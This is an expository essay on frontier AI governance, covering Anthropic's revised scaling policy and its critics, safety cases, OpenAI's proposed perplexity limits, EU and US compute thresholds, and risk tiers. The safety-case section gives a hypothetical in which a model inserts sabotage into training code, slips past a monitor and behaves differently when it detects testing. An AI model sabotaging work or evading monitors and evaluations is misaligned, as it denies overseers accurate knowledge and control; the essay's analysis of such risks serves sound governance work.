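If Anthropic releases a model under these conditions, its main remaining duty is to explain the decision. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significant further risk. Each report must describe how a catastrophe might happen, what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

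The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic must then describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

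Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete copy within a week of the board receiving its copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot block a release, and Anthropic may already have decided by the time they comment.

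Karnofsky defends the late requirement for outside review by saying that Anthropic has almost no experience with such reviews and would have little recourse if a reviewer with access to secret details publicly judged it unfairly. He admits that the requirement should ideally apply earlier, and says the company is already arranging reviews that the policy does not demand. Williams and Freund reply that until outside review becomes routine, Anthropic will largely be assessing its own work. They still count the reports as progress, because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Mowshowitz objects that a report every three to six months is slow when new models arrive every two months, and that the policy sets no check that a model must pass before release. Anthropic must publish an update when it releases a significantly more capable model, but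 the update does not need outside approval.

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which Anthropic will grade itself. In the first version, Anthropic aimed to keep central records of all critical AI development and to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic may change these goals, but it says it will try not to weaken one simply because it cannot meet it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate staff almost as well as the threat of a pause did, since the goals are more specific and realistic, but he calls this an open question.

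### Revising an argument when the evidence changes

Anthropic's 2024 policy replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to show, through a safety argument, that a model was far enough below each threshold. When the company could no longer show this for biological weapons in May 2025, that alone was enough to require the stricter protections.

According to the new policy, arguments about sabotage are likely to change in a similar way. Early arguments can rely on a model's inability to carry out sabotage, but later ones will probably have to rely on monitoring, restricted access or evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people.

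Evaluators instruct a model to slip harmful changes into training code, and it succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. The developer argues that the model is too unskilled to be a serious danger. That argument no longer holds for its next model, which succeeds in 40 attempts. The developer adds a monitoring system, which catches 95 of the same 100 attempts. If the system is equally likely to miss successful and failed attempts, about 2 successful attempts will go undetected, as many as succeeded with the earlier model. But if all five missed attempts are successful ones, 5 will. The developer needs to test how well the system catches successful sabotage before it can claim that the risk is unchanged.

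Researchers then discover that the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. The 40 and the 95 are now both unreliable, and the revised argument fails too. The developer could cut off the model's access to training code and build a new argument on that restriction. Until it does, it has no sound basis for claiming the model is safe to use there.

A fixed threshold of 20 successes would have worked less well here in some respects. It would have required the same listed safeguards for the second model whether or not monitoring already worked, and none for an unmonitored model that succeeded 19 times. But a safety argument lets a developer keep changing defences until one seems good enough, and this developer chose monitoring after seeing its old defence fail. To limit this, the safety case could include a few fixed lines, stating at the outset which findings would defeat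 the argument and what the developer would then do.

Safety cases can also come before training. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised older frameworks for concentrating on finished models. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any major round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. There is no finished model to test at that stage, so the argument has to rely more on forecasts and on monitoring during training.

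### Promises people had relied on

Many objections to Anthropic's new policy concern the promise it replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Aysja writes that people made career decisions based on it.

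In the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to act on it, but argues that the company broke promises and made future agreements harder. Under the old policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has now said it is willing to pass a dangerous threshold first. Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead weakens this objection, but offers no protection when competitors are close behind.

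Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion, he says he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and he asks for specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. He also denies that the company can revise the policy on a whim, saying that this change took a year after he first pushed for it in February 2025. He wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is wrong. He argues that waiting to revise the policy until a threshold was about to force a pause would have sent competitors a worse message.

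Anthropic says it could have kept its numbered safety levels by defining the higher ones to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to agree that candour was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

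Even if Anthropic was right to change the policy, the loss of trust matters more under the new one, because a safety case may depend on secret evidence. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. A company can always convince itself that its argument is good if enough is at stake. Anthropic would prefer independent judges, which would answer this objection, but its policy does not yet give anyone outside the company that authority.

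### OpenAI's proposal for limits that move

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed combining the two approaches by setting industry-wide capability thresholds and requiring developers to demonstrate safety before going beyond each one. OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter AI systems become than people. The limits could change as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. The company argues that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could still monitor a model's behaviour.

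Public evidence that competitors were complying with a shared limit could supply the assurance that Anthropic's commitments require.

Pachocki had argued for perplexity as the yardstick eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports its logarithm, which falls as prediction improves. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics roughly 0.76. With natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.99 typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37 per cent, and one that scores 0.76 gives it about 47 per cent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be.

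Perplexity would be a poor limit on its own. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all the progress from reasoning and other later training. Text also has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki warns that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence, so equal steps in perplexity would permit ever larger jumps in ability.

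Companies can compare their scores if they share test data and methods. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's evaluation data and tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called that access a special case and suggested that other developers might need a different unit and different test data.

OpenAI's post gives no value for the first threshold and no test of whether people can monitor a model well enough. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to tools that monitor models by reading their written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that his essay does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's later post left these questions open and named no one to enforce the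 limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* (2026), and said the details would matter a lot.

The post also does not specify how to measure growth in human capabilities or whether a person working with an AI system counts as more capable. If so, better AI could itself justify a higher limit on AI. OpenAI gives reasons for raising the limits but no procedure for lowering them if a monitoring method developers trusted stops working. By then, several companies might already have trained models up to the higher limit.

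## The case for a compute threshold in law that an agency can move

Legislators can bind developers who disagree with a limit, but they need a measure that companies, regulators and courts would calculate in much the same way. In late 2023 the White House and the European Union's negotiators both chose training compute, and both gave officials the power to change the threshold later.

### Why lawmakers chose computation

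*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training starts. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take because they have to plan the model and reserve the chips in advance. A common estimate for a standard language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling the parameters raises this to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The developer of the larger model therefore knows before training that it will need stronger protection against theft, whereas it could learn this from a capability test only once there was a model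 to steal.

Outsiders can also, in principle, check a developer's compute total. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so 10²⁵ operations take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or ten weeks on 5,300 chips. Real runs need more chip time because chips seldom work at full speed. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour and could confirm a developer's total without seeing its data or code.

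The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Meters built into the chips would be harder to cheat. But by one estimate Ansari cites, chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

A compute threshold also spares small developers without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and $70 million for a 10²⁶ run. These estimates use optimistic prices and leave out staff and earlier experiments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that only a few companies can do the largest runs, perhaps once or twice a year, and that compliance would take a small part of their budgets.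 This protection weakens as chips improve. The computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and at that rate a run that costs $7 million today would cost about $2.6 million in three years.

### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a legislature should attach only light or reversible duties to a compute threshold. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer might also have to guard the model closely during training as a precaution,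 but could relax that protection if the model turned out to be harmless.

Other laws work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users there, although one more user does not make a platform dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does.

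The filter argument answers the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because their developers only have to do some testing and paperwork. It does little to answer the concern that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, and most of the technical objections are about those models.

### Capability that the count misses

Distillation lets a developer train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the teacher and 2 × 10²⁴ for the student, the student is at a fifth of the EU threshold. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, counts computation spent on generating synthetic data, so the computation used to produce the teacher's answers should count towards the student's total. But the recital does not list the computation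 used to train the teacher, even though most of what the student learns comes from that training.

Developers have other ways to stay below the threshold. They could train several smaller models and combine their outputs, a risk that Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They could also divide a training run among several data centres or countries. Ansari finds that no regulator has an independent technical means of detecting such methods.

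People also disagree about which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total compute, and the most they knew of for a large model was about 14 per cent. But they accept that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, even though its official total had barely changed. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that such improvements were unlikely to let small models overtake much larger ones, which benefit from the same techniques. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements.

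Their case for leaving out the later stages has weakened. OpenAI now expects some rounds of reinforcement learning to make its models meaningfully more capable. The EU's recital, which counts all the computation meant to improve a model before release, fits current practice better.

Neither method counts the computation people use on a model after its release. A model that attempts a problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer may solve one it would fail in a single attempt. Its training compute is the same either way, so a user with a large budget can have a more capable system than its training compute would lead an agency to expect. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might become less important, but expected the change to be gradual. That would give an agency time to respond, but lowering the threshold would be a poor response if much of the relevant computation happens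 after training.

### Three years of drift

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Over the next three years, it would have to lower the number to keep covering models of the same capability, or raise it to keep covering only the leading models. The size of the change would depend on how quickly training algorithms become more efficient and how quickly training compute grows.

| What the threshold follows | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
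|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same capability, if algorithms improve 3x a year | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| The same capability, if algorithms improve 6x a year | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| The largest training runs, if they grow 5x a year | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

By the third year, the two goals require thresholds about 3,400 times apart at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and 27,000 times apart at the faster rate. A threshold left at 10²⁵ meets neither goal, since it covers models far behind the leaders and misses new models that are trained with less compute but are as capable as the ones it was written to cover. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock (2024) describe how a legal proxy can stop working as technology changes, leaving a rule ineffective or even counterproductive. They expect compute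 thresholds to cover both too much and too little soon after taking effect.

All the rates are uncertain. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Heim and Koessler cite, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an improvement of about 2.8x a year. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The 6x rate is therefore a high case, slightly above that range. The study measured how well models predict text, so its estimate may miss gains from training in reasoning.

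The growth of training runs is better documented. Heim and Koessler report about 4x a year since 2010, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates that recent growth for leading language models is closer to 5x. At 4x, the threshold in the last row would reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. Even at the slowest of these rates, 1.8x for algorithms and 4x for training runs, the two goals would by then require thresholds more than 350 times apart. Better estimates would change the size of the gap, but a regulator would still have to choose whether to raise or lower the threshold.

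A threshold that tracked a constant capability would soon cover many developers. Two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by mid-2024, according to the data that Pistillo and colleagues use. A threshold at 3.7 × 10²³ would cover many of those and a growing number of their successors. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, a capability that first cost $7 million to train would cost a little under $100,000 three years later. Many university departments could afford that, and the threshold would no longer limit the regulator's attention to a few models.

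A threshold can rise with the largest training runs to avoid covering so many systems. Belfield describes the 10²⁶ threshold as intended to rise this way, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) worry about missing dangerous models. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs. They see better algorithms as a reason to revise a fixed limit, because less computation will be enough to build a dangerous model.

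Heim and Koessler take a position between these. In their view, the threshold might need to fall, but no faster than algorithms improve. It could fall more slowly, or even rise, if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do or if society becomes better at coping with attacks. They also expect a precautionary threshold to rise as evidence shows that models of a certain size are safe. But the evidence might equally show that these models are dangerous, so an agency should not plan on an increase.

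A law could reduce the conflict by using more than one threshold. Pistillo and colleagues describe tiers in which more computation brings heavier duties. A developer above the lower threshold might only have to file a short notice, while one near the frontier would have to undergo full evaluations. The agency would then have some information about capable models trained with less compute, without fully inspecting each one. The lower tier would still grow quickly, though, and the notices would be of little use if the agency didn't have time to read them.

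### Ways to write revision into the law

In most laws and proposals, the legislature sets a starting threshold and an agency may change it. This lets officials weigh evidence that no formula would include, such as a new defence against cyberattacks, but it also lets them do nothing.

Delegation can still be slow. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule and takes comments before the rule takes effect. It can skip this step if it has good cause, but opponents can challenge that in court. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could authorise interim rules, which take effect before the agency takes comments. They also advise Congress to state the agency's power clearly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

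A scheduled review makes it harder for an agency to ignore whether its threshold should change. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for it. All the agencies it surveyed said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to examine the American threshold at least every couple of months, but few agencies could keep that up if each review involved public comment. It would be more realistic for an agency to do a quick internal check and begin a full procedure only when the figures had moved.

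Automatic indexing changes a threshold without anyone deciding to, so a law can stop covering developers whose models have not changed. For example, a law could keep its threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP and would cover three other developers training at 3 × 10²⁶. If the leader then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and the law would no longer cover the other three.

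Lawmakers can also index the threshold to capability by using effective compute. The law would specify, say, "10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency", and the figure would adjust for better algorithms as pensions adjust for inflation. But researchers have no agreed way to measure this efficiency, and errors compound. If a statute assumed 3x progress a year and the true rate was 6x, its threshold would be eight times too high after three years. Pistillo and colleagues add that such an index would not account for improvements in protective measures.

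Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less computation than its predecessors needed. If the earlier models took 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one took 4 × 10²⁴, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10²⁴ or lower, with a large margin to allow for inaccurate tests. The proposal does not specify which tests to use, and the panel could respond only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

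An expiry clause ends the threshold on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This prevents an old number from staying in force through neglect, but if legislators cannot agree on a new one, the duties disappear. Expiry can instead apply to the delegated power to amend the threshold. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, opposes this. If the power ended, the threshold would stay at 10²⁵ and only a new law could change it.

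Letting an agency move the threshold, with a fixed review date, seems the best of these arrangements, perhaps with an index that adjusts the threshold automatically if the agency misses its deadline. But to write the index, the legislature would have to decide whether the threshold should track capability or the frontier, a choice it could otherwise leave to officials.

### The European presumption

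In the AI Act, exceeding a compute threshold is one of several ways a model can enter a regulated class. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its equipment from attack.

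Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission by arguing that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. For example, a provider that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model might argue that the model translates well but performs poorly at science and programming. The Commission can accept the argument and free the provider from the extra duties, or reject it as insufficiently supported.

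The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

- the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the results of capability tests
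- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The distilled student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could enter the class this way. A provider that disagrees with its designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The 10²⁵ figure mainly determines who must make the argument. The company has to show why a model above it should escape the extra duties, while the Commission has to show why a model below it belongs with the most advanced ones. If the figure is too low, officials receive many notifications and requests for exemption. But if it is too high, they have to find dangerous models themselves, which is harder because providers don't have to report models below the threshold.

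Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, which can change set parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators. It must do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect "the state of the art", in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

This wording leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down. The mention of better algorithms could justify lowering it, while "the state of the art" suggests that it should rise with the leading models. Heim and Koessler favour the second reading, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and sets no date for the comparison. They suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency rests on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run,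 but they do not make the model more dangerous. The article also leaves out two of the best reasons to revise the threshold, namely better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can defend itself.

Even a willing Commission could not change the figure at once, because the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. Training runs that grow 5x a year would more than double in size in that time.

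### The pressure to move 10²⁵ in 2026

The number of models above the threshold has grown roughly in line with the calculation. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a few others that exceeded it according to outside estimates. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models worldwide. Its count relies partly on estimates and may include models not offered in Europe, so it only roughly indicates how many providers have European duties.

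Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi saw this as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

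Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and add a periodic review. The review is the more important part, because growth in training compute would soon offset a tenfold increase. If the largest runs grow 5x a year, they grow tenfold in about 17 months. European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, so in about May 2025 a threshold of 10²⁶ would have been as high relative to the largest runs as 10²⁵ was when they chose it. By December 2026 it would have been about 12 times too low to maintain that relative position.

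Predictability also favours an increase. If the Commission raises the threshold, some providers will lose duties they had planned for, and few will complain. Lowering it may bring companies under the rules halfway through a training run they had designed to stay below 10²⁵. The companies that would gain from an increase know that they would benefit, while a decrease might protect the public at large. If the Commission responded only to pressure, it would probably raise the threshold whatever the evidence about risk.

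The figure began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking duties that had already applied for a year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

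EU legislators had changed other parts of the Act only days earlier through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for models with systemic risk stayed on schedule.

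As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing the 10²⁵ figure or designated any model below it on the basis of its capabilities. The only evidence is that it has announced neither. If it has in fact done neither, the EU has kept its original number for three years while the largest training runs may have grown more than a hundredfold, and it has not yet used the designation power meant to make up for an outdated number.

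### Executive Order 14110

The American threshold did not last as long. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. The government was aiming at the next generation of models, so as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that large. Companies had to tell the government about plans to train such models and describe how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour. The order did not itself require companies to run these tests or install particular protections, so it came close to the light first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

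It also had a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less computation than general-purpose models, so they would have fallen below the main threshold. But a developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence and stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. The biological threshold would not apply, because most of the training data would be something else.

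The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it set figures that applied in the meantime. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The threshold lasted less than 15 months, and no official revised it in that time.

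An executive order can introduce a threshold faster than a legislature can, but the next president can remove it just as fast. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, but a change of Commission would not cancel its threshold. American state legislatures have since reused the 10²⁶ figure in laws that a president cannot revoke by signing an order.

### What happened to the supercomputer threshold

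American officials had already spent years revising a computing threshold for another purpose. From the early 1990s, the government limited exports of powerful computers, which foreign militaries could use to design weapons or break codes. It rated the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run rather than a speed, but regulators using either measure have had to account for rapidly improving hardware.

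In 1994 the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. For the tier that included China, Russia and India, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or 7,000 to civilian ones. The civilian threshold did not change for three and a half years. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush announced five increases, to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS.

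The threshold had risen 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7x a year. Training runs that grow 5x a year would increase by the same factor in about two years. Officials can evidently revise a threshold often once they decide to, but an AI regulator would need to raise its threshold about three times as fast to keep up with frontier training runs.

Congress had deliberately slowed the process. Its defence authorisation act for 1998 required the president to justify a new notification level for this group of countries and then wait 180 days before it took effect. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. The delay was a reasonable safeguard because it gave legislators a chance to object to looser controls, but meanwhile ordinary business computers were catching up with the threshold.

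Officials raised the threshold each time, largely because the machines had become too common to control, even though a weapons designer could do as much with 7,000 MTOPS in 2002 as in 1996. The government had let the threshold rise with the frontier and given up on tying it to a fixed level of capability. This made some sense for export controls, since a licence requirement achieves little once buyers can get the same machine elsewhere. A duty to test AI models does not lose its purpose in the same way, because a developer can still learn something from testing its model when many others are equally capable.

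Officials took longer to change the measure itself. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into one powerful machine. A threshold for each computer could not prevent this, however often officials adjusted it. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which the United States and other exporting countries had agreed on but which still rated computers one system at a time. The change came more than five years after the auditors' report, whereas officials had raised the old threshold five times in two and a half years.

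## The case for tying the class to harm, to the frontier or to the developer

The supercomputer threshold needed so many revisions because it measured processing speed, which improved every year. Some researchers would base AI rules on something steadier. Legislators could fix the amount of harm they will tolerate, or exempt models that fall more than a set distance behind the best current systems. They could also regulate large AI companies, whatever models they build.

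### A fixed limit on harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI start from the harm. A government might decide, for example, that no AI system may raise the chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts would build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and use it to estimate how capable a system could become before exceeding that limit. The estimate would help set the capability threshold.

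If defenders improve their security or a new criminal group appears, the analysts repeat the estimate and move the capability threshold but keep the limit on harm the same. Most revisions are then recalibrations. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid too little attention to how likely that is. A threshold set this way can be too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

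A common limit also lets developers compare different dangers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and very little risk from gas or blast would have failed the old test but pass the new one, although the public is no less safe overall.

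Someone still has to choose the limit, and older industries differ widely on what is acceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances allow a risk a thousand times higher than one that is unacceptable under Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations. The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

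Koessler and colleagues want companies to base decisions about a model mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still unreliable. Companies would use the limit on harm to check that those thresholds are set at the right level. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

### Tiers of expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to a whole set of classes. It reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. A developer would place each system in a tier according to the likelihood and severity of the harm it might cause. In the paper's illustration, an 85 per cent chance of fairly minor harm and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising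 those chances to 95 and 5 per cent might make both unacceptable.

A system can change tier after release even if nobody retrains it. A skilled new attacker or a new jailbreaking technique raises the risk, and the developer then has to add safeguards until the system is back below the threshold it crossed. Developers could not keep retesting every old model as tools improved, so Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained on similar amounts of data and compute, then testing one from each group. They add that researchers would first have to find out whether such models respond alike to new tools.

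As in a safety case, developers could choose their own safeguards. A company might compare a $500,000 filter that cuts misuse by a tenth with a cheaper, less effective one. Caputo and colleagues think regulators might do better to require particular safeguards while the science is immature, especially protection against the theft of model weights. They also want governments to supply some of the evidence, because an AI company is badly placed to find out which malicious groups exist and what they can do.

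### Updating the estimate

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that most companies' cyber thresholds are strict yes-or-no lines without probabilities. A few contain numbers. Magic's framework refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI proposed in an early framework to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

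They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that each have several states, with a probability for each state. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. When evidence about one variable arrives, an algorithm recalculates the probabilities of all the others. Where data are scarce, analysts can start with expert opinion, treating each opinion as a sample of a certain size so that real observations gradually outweigh it.

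Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The network uses variables such as how well a model writes and how good the email filters are to estimate whether an employee will open a malicious email. They also collect evidence that could supply the probabilities. In a 2024 experiment, a fully automated system persuaded 54 per cent of its targets to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing messages. In modelling from 2022, AI matched human experts, at 30 per cent, only under optimistic assumptions about its progress. The 2024 study also found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. Its results would therefore change the estimates for both attack and defence.

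A small invented example shows how a network could move a model between tiers, since the paper gives no finished network with numbers. A company defines its tiers by the yearly chance that criminals will use its model to steal $100 million through phishing. The risk is low below 1 per cent, medium from 1 to 5, high from 5 to 15, and intolerable above 15. The company puts the chance of such a theft at 10 per cent if the model writes phishing emails as well as an expert and at 1 per cent if it does not. Before testing, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is that good. The overall estimate is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per cent.

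The company then runs a trial in which volunteers click on the model's emails as often as on an expert's. A model that writes at expert level would produce this result 90 per cent of the time, and a weaker model would produce it 15 per cent of the time by luck. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the model writes at expert level:

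(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6

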